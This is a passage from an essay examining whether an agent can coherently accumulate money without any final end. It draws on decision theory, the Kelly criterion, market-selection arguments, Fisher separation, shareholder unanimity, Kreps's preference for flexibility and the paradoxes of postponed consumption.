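In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) makes the more basic objection that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

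Here is an example in the spirit of his argument. A host offers a guest one of two envelopes, marked $50 and $100, and she takes the $50. The next week the host offers her $50, $100 or $150, and she takes the $100. Both $50 and $100 were available each time, but she chose the $50 over the $100 the first time and the $100 over the $50 the second. She is confused if she is after money, but she has followed her rule perfectly if it is never to take the largest amount. We can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

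If Sen is right, whether an agent is consistent depends partly on what she is trying to do. Someone who always takes the largest envelope looks consistent because we assume that she wants money, but if she were trying to be modest, she would fail every time. The trader can still be consistent, because Sen requires only an objective, and a larger balance is one whether or not she wants it for its own sake. An observer who knows that she is trying to increase her balance can check her trades against that aim without knowing what the balance is for.

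### Utility as the missing end

Perhaps the trader does have a final end, utility, which everyone supposedly maximises. Piper (2008) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that utility maximisation is either empty or inconsistent if it is meant to explain all action.

The charge of emptiness is the easier one to accept. Followers of Hume put no limits on what final ends a person may have, so, as Piper points out, we can always explain behaviour by supposing a final end that it serves. On more careful versions of the theory, the agent must arrange all her ends into one order and act on it, which at least sounds like something a person could fail to do. Piper's example is Sylvester, who works out that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice, and he regrets the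 cavities he won't fill. If we say his poetry shows that he has changed his priorities, then no action of his could ever have counted against the theory. Nor can we easily say that he isn't acting, since publishing a magazine is surely an action. The natural description is that he is failing to maximise utility, which means that people don't always maximise it.

The charge of inconsistency applies if maximising utility is an end that always comes first. Nobody can justify such an end by its results, since, as Piper observes, it is no use recommending that someone maximise utility because doing so would maximise her utility. To rank it above her other ends, the agent would have to compare what she would lose by keeping it with what she would lose by giving it up. But if the end is universal, giving it up is not an option. Piper concludes that it both is and isn't ranked above the others.

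An economist can easily answer this second charge by denying that utility is an end. On this view, utility is a way of describing people's choices, and they needn't have heard of it. Piper allows that an observer may use utility this way to identify and assess rational action, and she says that her criticism doesn't affect the theory's use in market economics. But this answer doesn't help the trader, because if utility only describes her preference for larger sums, she can't also offer it as the reason for that preference.

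### More of what?

So far "more money" has sounded like a perfectly definite goal. It is definite only while prices stay the same.

Suppose that in January the trader has $100, a loaf of bread costs $1 and a week's rent costs $10. In June she has $150, bread still costs $1 and rent has gone up to $20. Whether she has more means than before depends on what she wants to buy. If she wants only bread, she can buy 150 loaves instead of 100. If she wants only a room, she can pay for seven and a half weeks instead of ten. If she wants five weeks' rent and the rest in bread, she gets 50 loaves in both months and is as well off as she was.

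Statisticians deal with this by choosing a basket of goods and tracking its cost. A basket of five weeks' rent and 50 loaves cost $100 in January and costs $150 in June, so prices have risen by half and the trader has only kept up with them. Judged by bread alone, prices haven't changed, and by rent alone they have doubled. Statisticians can choose between these baskets because they know roughly what people buy. The trader plans to buy nothing, so she has no basket.

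An agent who pursues money without a final end could measure her wealth by how much of the average household's basket of goods it buys, but it is hard to see why she should prefer that basket to a shipping company's. She could instead count dollars. But suppose the government replaces every hundred old dollars with one new dollar, and all prices fall to match. Her five million dollars becomes fifty thousand, so if she really counts dollars, she has lost 99 percent of what she values. She would more likely say that her money buys as much as it did before, but it is odd for this to reassure her if she doesn't want money for what it buys.

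Some comparisons don't need a basket. If she has more dollars and no price has risen, she can buy everything she could before and something extra. But "more purchasing power" doesn't rank January against June, and they aren't tied either. If they were, one more dollar in June would make June better. With $151, though, she can still pay for only about seven and a half weeks' rent, so the comparison still depends on what she wants. An agent who tries to maximise purchasing power with no purchases in mind therefore fails the very first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, completeness. The money-maximiser passed because we counted her winnings in dollars and left prices out of it. (The same difficulty comes back when people try to rank amounts of power without saying what the power is for.)

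### How much risk?

Even with fixed prices, wanting more money doesn't determine which gambles an agent should take. Suppose two people want money purely as a means. Each has $500 and can take a gamble with a 45% chance of doubling it and a 55% chance of losing it all. One needs $1,000 for an operation. She should accept, because her chance of having the operation goes from zero to 45%. The other needs $500 for this month's rent. He should refuse, because he can already pay the rent and the gamble would cut his chance of paying it to 45%.

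An agent who maximises expected money also refuses, because the gamble is worth only $450 on average. But this attitude is no more neutral than the other two, since it treats the millionth dollar as just as important as the first. People who want money to buy things rarely value it that way, because they buy the most urgent things first.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compares two business decisions, one of which has a higher average profit but a wider spread of possible results. He says that asking which is the maximum is "a nonsensical question". One can sensibly ask which distribution of results is best, but the answer depends on the chooser's preferences, and using the average ignores the spread. Alchian is right that "maximise profit" doesn't settle which decision to make, although an agent who goes by the average is, as we saw, consistent.

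The trouble gets worse when the bets repeat. *The Kelly Criterion* describes a game in which a player starts with $100 and can bet any part of her money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she bets on heads and wins, she gains the amount she staked. Betting $1 on heads on each of 300 tosses gives her an expected profit of $60, with almost no danger of going broke. She can do much better, depending on what "better" means.

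Each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so to maximise expected money she should stake everything on every toss. After ten tosses her expected fortune is $619. That average comes entirely from the case in which she wins all ten and has $102,400, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Otherwise she has nothing. Marx's merchant also put his whole capital back into every round, but he did well only because his profit was guaranteed in Marx's example.

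The alternative is to maximise the expected *growth rate*, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of her fortune. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, and John Kelly reached the same rule in 1956. If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, her expected logarithmic growth per toss is

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.2. So she stakes 20% of whatever she has. In a typical run of 300 tosses, with 180 wins and 120 losses, her $100 grows to about $42,000. If she staked 40% each time, the same run would leave her with about $48, even though her *expected* fortune would have grown by 8% with every toss.

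Staking 20% is sensible for many purposes, but suppose the player needs $100,000 after ten tosses and has no use for less. Staking 20% can't get her beyond $619 even if she wins every time, so she should stake everything, which gives her the only chance of reaching her target. Somebody building up a pension would be foolish to do the same. The trader has neither goal, so her wish for more money gives her no reason to prefer one policy to the other. She can pick one and follow it consistently, but her attitude to risk has to come from something other than that wish.

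### Making money without wanting it

All this assumes that somebody is choosing for the sake of money, but Alchian shows that a market can produce money-making behaviour even when nobody is. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and we might mistake their luck for foresight. Firms that make losses disappear similarly, whatever their owners intended. A firm needs only *some* profit to survive, not the most it could make.

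This also makes it risky to rely on what businesspeople say. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average firm will end up using less labour anyway. Alchian doesn't think real firms are as blind as the travellers. They copy whatever seems to have worked for others and sometimes try something new, but he doubts that this maximises their profits.

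In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that a firm will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" when its behaviour fits the maximisation of returns, whatever determines that behaviour. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they were maximising returns, even if no manager had ever tried to.

Whether selection favours maximisers depends on the details. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model firms with uncertain earnings whose managers can pay money out or keep it in the business. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected value of payouts, with later payouts counting for less. Each extra dollar kept in the firm earns less than the one before, so once capital reaches a certain level, the profit-maximising manager pays out any excess as fast as she can. But because her capital never rises above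 that level, a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and such a run is almost certain to come eventually. A manager who steadily pays out less than the firm earns on average has some chance of surviving for ever. If the new firms are varied enough, then after a long time practically none of the survivors will have been maximising profits.

In this model, managers who treat capital strictly as a means to payouts go bankrupt, while some who keep more than payouts justify stay in business. Someone who studied only the old firms couldn't tell whether their managers love capital for its own sake, because caution or habit would also lead them to keep the extra capital.

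*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) partly supports Friedman. In its main model, firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn, and under reasonable conditions the profit-maximisers drive out the rest. But prices may keep fluctuating, and the market may never reach the efficient state that textbooks predict. The owners' ends matter little in this model, because their survival depends on their rates of return and their discount factors, which measure patience, and not on how they value consumption within any one period. An opera lover and a gambler who are equally patient and earn the same returns have the same prospects, and either would be driven out if they were impatient.

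Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may gain an advantage by giving up some profit if this hurts its profit-maximising rivals even more. So selection can favour maximising profit, hoarding or spite, depending on the market.

Alchian's travellers also show why none of this is goal-directed. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the travellers on the old road would run out, and those stranded on the new road would start moving again. The traffic would shift towards the petrol without any traveller changing course. The travellers are like the thermostat without its designers, since nobody has to want anything for the traffic to shift. A firm that kept its habits only because they happened to be profitable could accumulate money for a century with no final end, but it wouldn't be a pure accumulator, because it wouldn't be pursuing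 money even as a means.

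## Acquiring means for ends that are unknown or someone else's

Company managers make money for shareholders they have never met. A manager may not know whether her shareholders are saving for a wedding, a hip operation or a boat, and nobody faults her for not asking. If she can sensibly pursue money without knowing what it is for, perhaps the trader can too.

### One project and two owners

Suppose a firm can put $100 into a project that will pay $115 in a year, and that anyone can borrow or lend at 10% interest. Ana owns the firm and wants to spend as much as she can this year. She could take out the $100 and spend it. But if the firm invests the money, she can borrow $104.55 today and use the project's $115 to repay the loan with interest next year. So she wants the firm to invest, even though the project pays nothing this year.

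Ben would rather wait. If he owned the firm, he could take out the $100 and lend it, which would give him $110 next year. The project would give him $115, so he would want the project too. The manager therefore doesn't need to know which of them she works for. She only needs to compare the project's $100 cost with today's value of $115 next year, which is $104.55 at the market rate of interest.

Economists call this result the Fisher separation theorem. If owners can borrow and lend freely at a single rate, they should all want the firm to choose the investments with the highest present value, no matter when or how they plan to spend the money. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, used the example of a landowner who could farm his land, plant trees on it or dig a mine. The mine pays $2,000 in its first year, $200 less each year after that, and nothing after the tenth. The farm pays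 $450 a year for ever. At 5% interest, the mine's income is worth $9,110 today and the farm's is worth $9,000. An owner who wants a steady income should still choose the mine, because if he lends out most of the early receipts he can give himself $455.50 a year for ever.

If nobody can borrow, Ana and Ben disagree. Investing would leave Ana with nothing to spend this year, so she would rather have her $100, while Ben still wants the project. The manager therefore has to know what her employer wants. Fisher describes people in Ana's position as "land poor". A man whose whole fortune is young trees, and who can't borrow against them, must either starve or give up some of his land.

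Even when everyone can borrow, people's ends still matter. At 5% interest the landowner should dig the mine, but at 4% he should plant trees, which pay little for years and then $500 a year for ever. At 4%, the trees are worth $11,300, the farm $11,250 and the mine $9,450. On Fisher's account, the interest rate depends partly on how impatient people are to spend. So the landowner can ignore his own impatience only because he relies on an interest rate that other people's impatience helped to set.

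### What the markets have to be like

Ana and Ben knew exactly what the project would pay. When the future is uncertain, a bank is not enough for the theorem to hold. Econlib quotes the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1970 statement of it, which requires "perfect competition and complete markets". Markets are complete if, for every circumstance that might arise, people can trade money that is paid only in that circumstance, such as a dollar paid only if next summer is wet.

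Suppose that a dollar payable in a wet summer costs 40 cents today and a dollar payable in a dry one costs 50 cents. A firm can make umbrellas, which will pay $200 if it is wet and $50 if it is dry, or ice cream, which will pay $50 if it is wet and $200 if it is dry. At these prices the umbrellas are worth $105 and the ice cream $120. One of the owners has a leaking roof and will need money if it rains. She still does better if the firm makes ice cream, because she can sell $150 of her dry-weather money for $75 and use that to buy $187.50 of wet-weather money. She will then have $237.50 if it is wet, compared with $200 from umbrellas, and the same $50 if it is dry.

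Without a market in wet and dry dollars, she wants the firm to make umbrellas, while an owner with a sound roof may want it to make ice cream. The manager has a worse problem than their disagreement, because without prices for wet and dry dollars the manager can't work out which product is more profitable. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of work on this subject, Zierhut and Hara (2025) explain that profit maximisation isn't a well-defined aim when markets are incomplete. Owners may agree about the value of anything they can trade, but each puts her own value on what they can't.

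Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that the manager should average the owners' valuations, giving more weight to owners with more shares. Zierhut and Hara explain that if she follows this rule, the owners won't find another use of the same investment that they would all prefer, even if they could compensate one another. But she would have to find out how much each owner values a dollar in wet weather, which comes close to asking what they want the money for, such as a roof.

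Perfect competition matters because a firm that can change prices affects its owners as customers too. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) mentions a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars. Suppose she owns a thousandth of the company, and charging $1,000 more per car would raise its profit by $500,000. Her share would be $500, so if she were about to buy a car, she would lose $500 overall. Ana and Ben had no such conflict because they didn't buy from their own firm.

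Economists disagree about how much incomplete markets matter in a large economy. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, showed that if each firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders will want it to maximise the market value of its shares, even if markets are incomplete. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, explain why. An investor might value a firm's shares because they pay well in wet summers and little else does. But if this benefits her significantly, it will also benefit many similar investors, who will bid up the share price until the benefit disappears. She then has no special reason to want the firm to do anything except raise its value.

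Given Hart's result, the manager can be fairly sure that her owners want more money, but less sure that they will agree on how to make it. Hart allows that shareholders who agree on maximising value may disagree about how to do it, since one may think that making umbrellas will raise the share price and another may think making ice cream will. Zierhut and Hara are more sceptical, because the result depends on strong assumptions, such as that each production plan leads to only one set of market outcomes. They conclude that even in a large economy, owners won't agree on a plan in advance unless other assets already let them trade whatever the firm could produce.

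Owners who care only about money can make a firm's choices inconsistent. *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig 2026) models a firm whose first owners invest and then sell it to new owners, who hire the workers and collect the dividends. If share prices match the dividends investors should expect, the two groups act together as if following one sensible plan. If prices depart from this even slightly, the first owners care about the sale price, the new owners care about the dividends, and the firm's decisions almost always fail to fit any single plan for making its owners better off. Seen as one agent, the firm then looks like a person with poor self-control, although everyone who runs it is rational and wants money.

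### Owners who care how the firm makes its money

The theorem also requires that the firm affects its owners only through the money it makes them. Milton Friedman defends a version of this in his 1970 essay, arguing that if shareholders want to give to charity, the firm should make as much money as it can and let them give it away themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this argument in the case of charity, because a shareholder can donate as easily as a company can.

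But Hart and Zingales argue that it fails when a firm's profits and the harm it does come from the same activity. If a chemical company saves money by releasing plastic waste, its shareholders can't easily use their dividends to collect the plastic. They ask why someone who would personally spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want her company to do the same. If she would, a manager who maximises profit serves her ends less well, even though she receives more money.

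Their most detailed example is a vote at Costco, a retailer, on whether to stop using antibiotics in raising chickens. Suppose that stopping would cost the company $120 and would be worth $180 to the public, because fewer bacteria would become resistant. With three equal owners, each would lose $40. The rest of the world, including the other two owners, would gain $180 and lose $80, a net gain of $100. An owner who gives other people's interests a weight of λ, where her own have a weight of one, will vote to stop if

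−40 + 100λ > 0

which means that λ must be more than 0.4. With a hundred equal owners, each would lose only $1.20, and the net gain to everyone else would be $61.20. An owner would now vote to stop if she gave other people's interests a weight of just 2%. So spreading the shares among more people, which makes it harder for a manager to know her owners, also makes it more likely that they will want something other than profit.

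Hart and Zingales argue that profit is not neutral between owners who disagree. If a firm gives up profit to reduce pollution, the owners who don't mind pollution lose money, but polluting for profit harms the owners who object to it. They recommend letting shareholders vote on such questions, though they concede, in a passage that ProMarket quotes, that maximising market value could be the second-best objective if shareholders' social preferences differ enough. Even then, the manager would be using money as a compromise between the owners' ends, which is different from not needing to know those ends.

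The manager's work still makes sense because she can say that she pursues money for whatever the owners want. If the trader owned the firm instead of Ana or Ben, she could have $104.55 to spend today instead of $100, or $115 next year instead of $110, but she would have no use for any of it. The manager could still compare the projects' present values but could no longer explain why the project with the higher value was worth choosing.

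### Ends nobody has yet

An agent can also acquire means to her own ends before she knows what those ends are, and people often do the same for children. Kant observes in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that parents don't know what ends their children will adopt later in life. Parents therefore have their children learn a great many things, so that they will be skilled in the means to all sorts of ends, even though the parents can't be sure that the children will ever adopt any particular one.

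The parents' reason is partly that some means take longer to acquire than others. A girl who discovers at twenty that she wants to be a surgeon can start studying medicine then, but it would be rather late to start learning to read. If her parents had waited to teach her anything until she knew what she wanted, they would have ruled out many of the things she could have wanted.

Kant doesn't think skill is enough. The rules a doctor needs to cure a patient and the rules a poisoner needs to kill him are equally good as rules of skill. He complains that parents care so much about skill that they usually neglect to teach their children to judge which ends are worth having. (Pragmatists such as Dewey later went further and questioned whether anyone can choose means well without also examining the ends.) Kant also thinks happiness is one end we can safely attribute to every human being. So the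 pupil in his example already has an end, though nobody knows which more particular ends she will pursue.

John Rawls relies on similar ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own talents, their social position or what they think makes a life good. Rawls argues that they can still prefer some rules to others, because they all want more of what he calls primary goods. These include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person's plan of life is. Someone who turns out to want a life of poverty loses nothing, since nobody will force her to keep her share.

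Rawls's original position is closer to the trader's position than anything in the theory of the firm. The people in it want wealth as a means, but they can't name anything they would buy with it. They do know that they have plans of life, even though they don't know what those plans are. If they knew that they had no plans and never would, Rawls could not explain why they want primary goods.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods aren't equally valuable for every conception of a good life. They help more with plans that a person can carry out by herself than with plans that require a particular kind of community. A large income, for example, is more useful to someone who wants a yacht than to someone who wants to live in a village where everyone keeps the Sabbath. If Nagel is right, someone who accumulates wealth for unknown purposes is betting on which purposes she will have.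 The bet may be a good one, but she can't judge that without some idea of which purposes are likely.

### A taste for longer menus

The economist David Kreps gave an exact account of such bets in "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979). Suppose a woman is booking a table today for dinner on Friday. One restaurant serves only fish, another only chicken, and a third both. If she knew she would want fish, the third restaurant would be no better than the first. So if she strictly prefers the third to each of the others, she presumably isn't sure what she will want.

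For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that on Friday she will want fish and a 40% chance that she will want chicken. Getting the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and getting the other is worth 2. The restaurants are then worth:

- fish only: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8
- chicken only: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2
- both: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

Having chicken on the menu as well as fish is therefore worth 3.2 to her. If she becomes certain that she will want fish, the fish restaurant is worth 10, and the extra dish is worth nothing.

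Kreps started from preferences between menus and worked back to the uncertainty. He assumed that a person can rank all the possible menus in a consistent order, and that her ranking meets two further conditions. Adding dishes never makes a menu worse. And if adding fish to a menu makes no difference to her, then adding fish to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising

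V(menu) = the sum, over her possible future tastes s, of the highest U(dish, s) on the menu

where U(dish, s) is the value of a dish to her if her taste turns out to be s. In the example, one taste is for fish and the other is for chicken, and the values of U already include their probabilities.

Money works like a very long menu. An evening's $20 could buy either dinner or a film, and its value to someone who doesn't yet know which she will want is an average of what each would be worth to her if she wanted it. This also lets a saver with purposes to come do what the trader couldn't, and compare $100 in January with $150 in June, when bread still cost $1 a loaf but a week's rent had gone up from $10 to $20. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she will want only bread and a 20% chance that she will want only a room, and that a week in a room would be worth as much to her as ten loaves. Measured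 in loaves, her money is worth 100 in January. In June it is worth

0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 75 = 135

so she is richer in June. With the odds reversed, her money in June is worth only 90 and she is richer in January. She can't name her purpose, but the probabilities are enough to make her preferences complete.

Kreps's first condition excludes some reasonable people. A dieter may prefer a restaurant with no cake on the menu, because she expects to want the cake and doesn't want to eat it. Derek Parfit described a more serious case. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his socialist ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document now that will give the land away automatically. He gives up the land because he expects to have purposes that it would serve.

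So expecting to want something doesn't always give a person a reason to acquire the means to it. She must also have a reason to help her future self. Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people normally do, because a reason that someone will have later is already a reason for her to prepare. If she will need to speak Italian next year, she should start learning it now, even if it doesn't interest her yet. Others would say that the saver needs a present wish for her later plans to succeed. On that view she already has a final end, though not a very specific one.

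Also, Kreps's theorem shows only that we can *describe* someone who likes long menus as uncertain about her tastes, not that she is uncertain. She might like having a choice for its own sake and always order the fish. She could still meet all of Kreps's conditions, and an observer who took the formula literally would wrongly conclude that she might want chicken. The trader might be like her and enjoy the thought of everything she could buy. In that case, having options is itself one of the trader's final ends, and she isn't a pure accumulator. Agents that researchers build to keep their options open also raise the question of whether they value options for their own sake.

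### Waiting for something worth buying

*Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination* (Kosowsky 2024) models an agent who doesn't know what she will be able to buy, or when. The example is a funding agency whose budget expires on a fixed date. Proposals arrive at random, and the agency learns how good each one is only when it arrives. It can then spend some of its budget on the proposal or keep the money for a better one. The value of the budget at any moment is the total utility the agency can expect from its future chances to spend.

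In the simplest version, the agent has one indivisible unit to spend. Each opportunity has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and spending the unit gives her that much utility. Let V be the value of keeping the unit. When an opportunity arrives, she should take it if its quality is above V. The probability of this is 1 − V, and on average she then gains half of 1 − V compared with keeping the unit. So before she knows its quality, an opportunity offers her an expected gain of

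(1 − V)² / 2

As time passes without an opportunity, she has fewer of these gains to look forward to, and V falls until it reaches zero at the deadline. If opportunities arrive at an average rate of λ per day, and the deadline T is T − t days away, Kosowsky shows that

V = 1 − 2 / (λ(T − t) + 2)

Here λ(T − t) is the number of opportunities she can expect before the deadline. The unit is worth 0.9 if she expects eighteen, 0.5 if she expects two, and nothing if she expects none.

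The agent can look a lot like a miser. With eighteen opportunities to come, she turns down anything worth less than 0.9, which means that she refuses nine offers out of ten. Someone who watched her for a week might easily conclude that she loved money and hated spending it. As the deadline approaches, though, she becomes less choosy, and in the last few minutes she will accept almost anything. (Her stock doesn't grow while she waits. If it did, she would have another reason to put off spending.)

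The trader could use this model to explain why she has never bought anything, by saying that nothing good enough has come along yet. But that explanation works only if she thinks something might. If she expects no worthwhile opportunities, her money has no value in the model.

### A very small chance of wanting something

In all these models, money gets its value from an end that somebody has or may come to have. The manager's reason for acquiring means depends on the owners' ends, the parents' on the child's, and the diner's on what she may want on Friday. If the diner could never want any dish, every menu would have the same value to her, and she would have no reason to prefer a longer one. The models therefore show how it can be coherent to save for ends one doesn't have yet, but not how it can be coherent to accumulate money for no end at all.

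Even a very small chance of wanting something later can give an agent reason to acquire money now. Kosowsky proves that if we multiply the utility of every purchase by the same positive number, the value of the stock changes by that factor and the agent's decisions about saving and spending stay the same. An agent who cares a millionth as much about every possible purchase will therefore accept and reject the same ones. Lowering the probability of wanting something has a similar effect when nothing else is at stake. Suppose a woman wants nothing now, but there is one chance in a million that she will someday want to build an observatory. Rest, company and comfort mean nothing to her, so she gives up nothing by working, and even that chance is reason enough to spend her whole life making money.

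Ordinary people can't argue like this, because they have other ends. Someone who hates getting up at six won't do it every day for forty years on the one-in-a-million chance that they might someday want an observatory. The argument works only for an agent with almost no other ends, which is roughly how the trader describes herself.

Whether her long hours make sense depends on how sure she is that she will never want anything. Most people who say they don't expect to want anything still allow that they might, and people are often wrong about what they will want. If she sees even a slight chance that she will one day have a use for the money, she is saving for that possible use. But if she is certain she never will, she has no more reason to trade than to do nothing.

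## Why an agent that only accumulates never spends

The funding agency in Kosowsky's model had a budget that didn't grow and that expired on a set date. Without those two features, an agent who has a good use for her money may still never spend it.

Suppose a woman has $100 in an account that pays 5% a year. She wants to spend it all on one party, and a party that costs twice as much is twice as good. She will live forever, prices never change, and she cares as much about a party in a hundred years as about one tonight. When should she hold the party?

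If she waits a year she will have $105, so next year is better than tonight. In a hundred years she could give a party costing $13,150. Whichever date she considers, a later one is better. So if she asks herself every year whether to hold the party now or wait another year, she will always wait and the party will never happen, which is worse than holding it on any date, including tonight.

Each step looks like an improvement because she compares a party now with a party next year, but next year she doesn't hold it. Foreseeing this doesn't help much. If she expects to wait for ever, she should hold the party tonight. But next year she would be in the same position and reach the same conclusion, so if she waits she can expect a $105 party, which means she should wait. Whatever she predicts about her own behaviour, acting on the prediction makes it false.

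Her preferences are consistent. She ranks every date above the one before it and "never" below them all. But the orthodox theory, as Thoma set it out, also requires her to choose an option that she ranks highest, and she has no such option because every date has a later one that she prefers.

Discounting may help. At a discount rate of 3%, she divides the value of a party by 1.03 for every year of delay (a discount factor of about 0.97).

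| When she holds the party | What she can spend | Value today at 3% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| In 1 year | $105 | 102 | 98 |
| In 10 years | $163 | 121 | 83 |
| In 50 years | $1,147 | 262 | 39 |
| In 100 years | $13,150 | 684 | 15 |
| Never | $0 | 0 | 0 |

If she discounts the party at 3% a year, her money grows faster than her interest in the party fades, so she still waits forever. At 7%, she holds it tonight. At exactly 5%, the rate at which her money grows, every date is worth 100. She could then put the party off each year without ever making things worse, but if she always did, she would never hold it and would get nothing.

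Real people die, but that doesn't always get them to spend. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a £2,000 debt that has been doubling every year. The professor who owes it offers him £4,000 if he will wait another year, and the tailor agrees. The professor then tells the children that he will never have to pay, because the tailor will go on doubling the debt until he dies. A tailor who understood the risk could make the same choice. If he has a 10% chance of dying each year, waiting gives him a 90% chance of £4,000, which is worth £3,600 on average, more than the £2,000 he could collect now. The same calculation favours waiting every year until he dies.

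### Wine that keeps improving

The philosopher John Pollock gave a neater version in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his description of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever". The puzzle is when to drink it.

The wine needn't become infinitely good. Suppose its quality after t years is

100 − 50 / (t + 1)

The wine's quality starts at 50, rises to 75 after one year, 90 after four, 95 after nine and 99 after forty-nine, but never reaches 100. Because the wine improves every year, there is no best time to open the bottle, and an owner who always waits for something better never drinks it.

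The ceiling on quality makes the puzzle less serious. If she opens the bottle after forty-nine years, she misses at most one point of quality, while the woman with the party misses an unlimited amount whatever date she picks. A little impatience also settles when to drink the wine. At a discount rate of only 1%, the best time is after six years.

Donors to charity face a more serious version of this problem. Moller (2006) considers whether people should delay aid that would save lives. Suppose future lives matter as much as present ones, there will still be people to save, saving a life will get cheaper, and a donor can increase her wealth in the meantime. She can then apparently save more people by investing now and giving later. Moller takes this argument seriously but aims to explain it rather than vindicate it. If the assumptions hold every year, a donor who follows this argument never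 saves anyone, even though saving lives is about as good a final end as a person could have.

### Koopmans's postponed splurge

The economist Tjalling Koopmans encountered the puzzle in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965) while working out how much a society should save. In his model, labour and capital produce output, and a planner divides it between consumption and new capital. More consumption per person is better, but each increase matters less than the one before. Koopmans proved that no savings plan is best if the population grows at a steady rate and the planner multiplies each year's utility by the number of people alive, without discounting.

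Shiell (2005) explains why in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. Capital earns a return, and people can later run it down to fund a splurge. A splurge is worth more in total when more people share it, and the planner can reach any number of people by waiting for the population to grow. Suppose 1,000 people could have a feast today and the population grows at 3% a year. If the planner invests enough for capital to keep pace, about 19,200 people could have an equally good feast in a century. Waiting is therefore always better, and in the limit the planner saves everything. Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" (quoted in Shiell).

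The population growth is essential. Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that a planner who does not discount the future can still find a best plan for a population of constant size. He compared plans by how far they fall short of the highest attainable utility. Koopmans could extend this to a growing population only by counting each generation equally, whatever its size, so that a person in a large generation counts for less than a person in a small one. He saw no way to give everyone equal weight, and took this to suggest that an open-ended future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

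Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that people who gave the future the same weight as the present could never get trapped in endless saving, whether they succeeded in doing the most good or only tried to. It is hard to see how people who saved forever could be doing the most good, since their saving would benefit nobody. Rendall argues that the real problem is that we can't foresee when the world will end. A planner who knew the date could work backwards from it.

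### Leaving nothing of value unused

Economists have a rule against dying rich by mistake. The transversality condition requires that a plan leave nothing of value unused at the end. Shiell writes it as

λ(T) k(T) = 0

where k(T) is the capital left at the final date T, and λ(T) is how much one more unit of capital would be worth then. The product is zero only if the planner has nothing left or if what she has left is worthless. A tourist leaving an island whose banknotes nobody abroad will accept should spend her last note, unless the shops have nothing she wants.

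When there is no final date, economists usually require that the present value of whatever remains unspent shrink towards zero. The woman with the party fails this test. A dollar in a year's time is worth about 95 cents today, because 95 cents will grow into it. At the same rate, the $13,150 she will have in a hundred years is worth $100 today. The same is true of her balance in any other year, so the present value of her unspent money stays at $100 however long she waits.

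The trader passes the test because one more dollar is worth nothing to her at any date, so she can leave millions unspent without giving up anything she values. People fail the test when they have a use for their money but don't spend it on that use.

Saving everything forever is also inefficient. Mitra and Ray (2012), in *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule*, call a plan efficient if no other feasible plan gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. They point out that when time has no end, a plan can fail this test even if it wastes nothing at any moment.

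Suppose a farmer who sows x bushels of corn harvests 20√x bushels. If she sows 100, she harvests 200, so she can eat 100 and sow the rest. If she sows 225, she harvests 300, but sowing 225 again leaves only 75 to eat. If she sows her entire harvest every year, she never eats any of it, and the harvest climbs towards 400 bushels, all of which she needs for the next sowing.

Economists use the term "golden rule" for the stock that leaves the most to consume each year, here 100 bushels. A farmer who regularly sows 225 could cut back to 100 and eat 200 bushels this year and 100 every year after, instead of 75 a year. More generally, by the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, a plan is inefficient if its stock stays above the golden rule by some fixed margin from a certain date onwards. Mitra and Ray show that the theorem fails if the amount left to consume rises again at some larger stock, as it might if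 a big enough farm could use a better plough. It can then be efficient to build up extra stock, but saving everything for ever is still inefficient.

In this criticism, the farmer benefits only from what she eats. But she might also enjoy the sight of a full barn, and some economists allow for such tastes by putting wealth itself in the utility function.

### Value that comes only from later value

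The party, the wine and the feast would all be good if they ever happened. The trader has nothing like that to miss. We can usually write the value of holding something as whatever it pays now plus the discounted value of holding it next period. If it never pays anything, only the second part remains:

V(t) = δV(t + 1)

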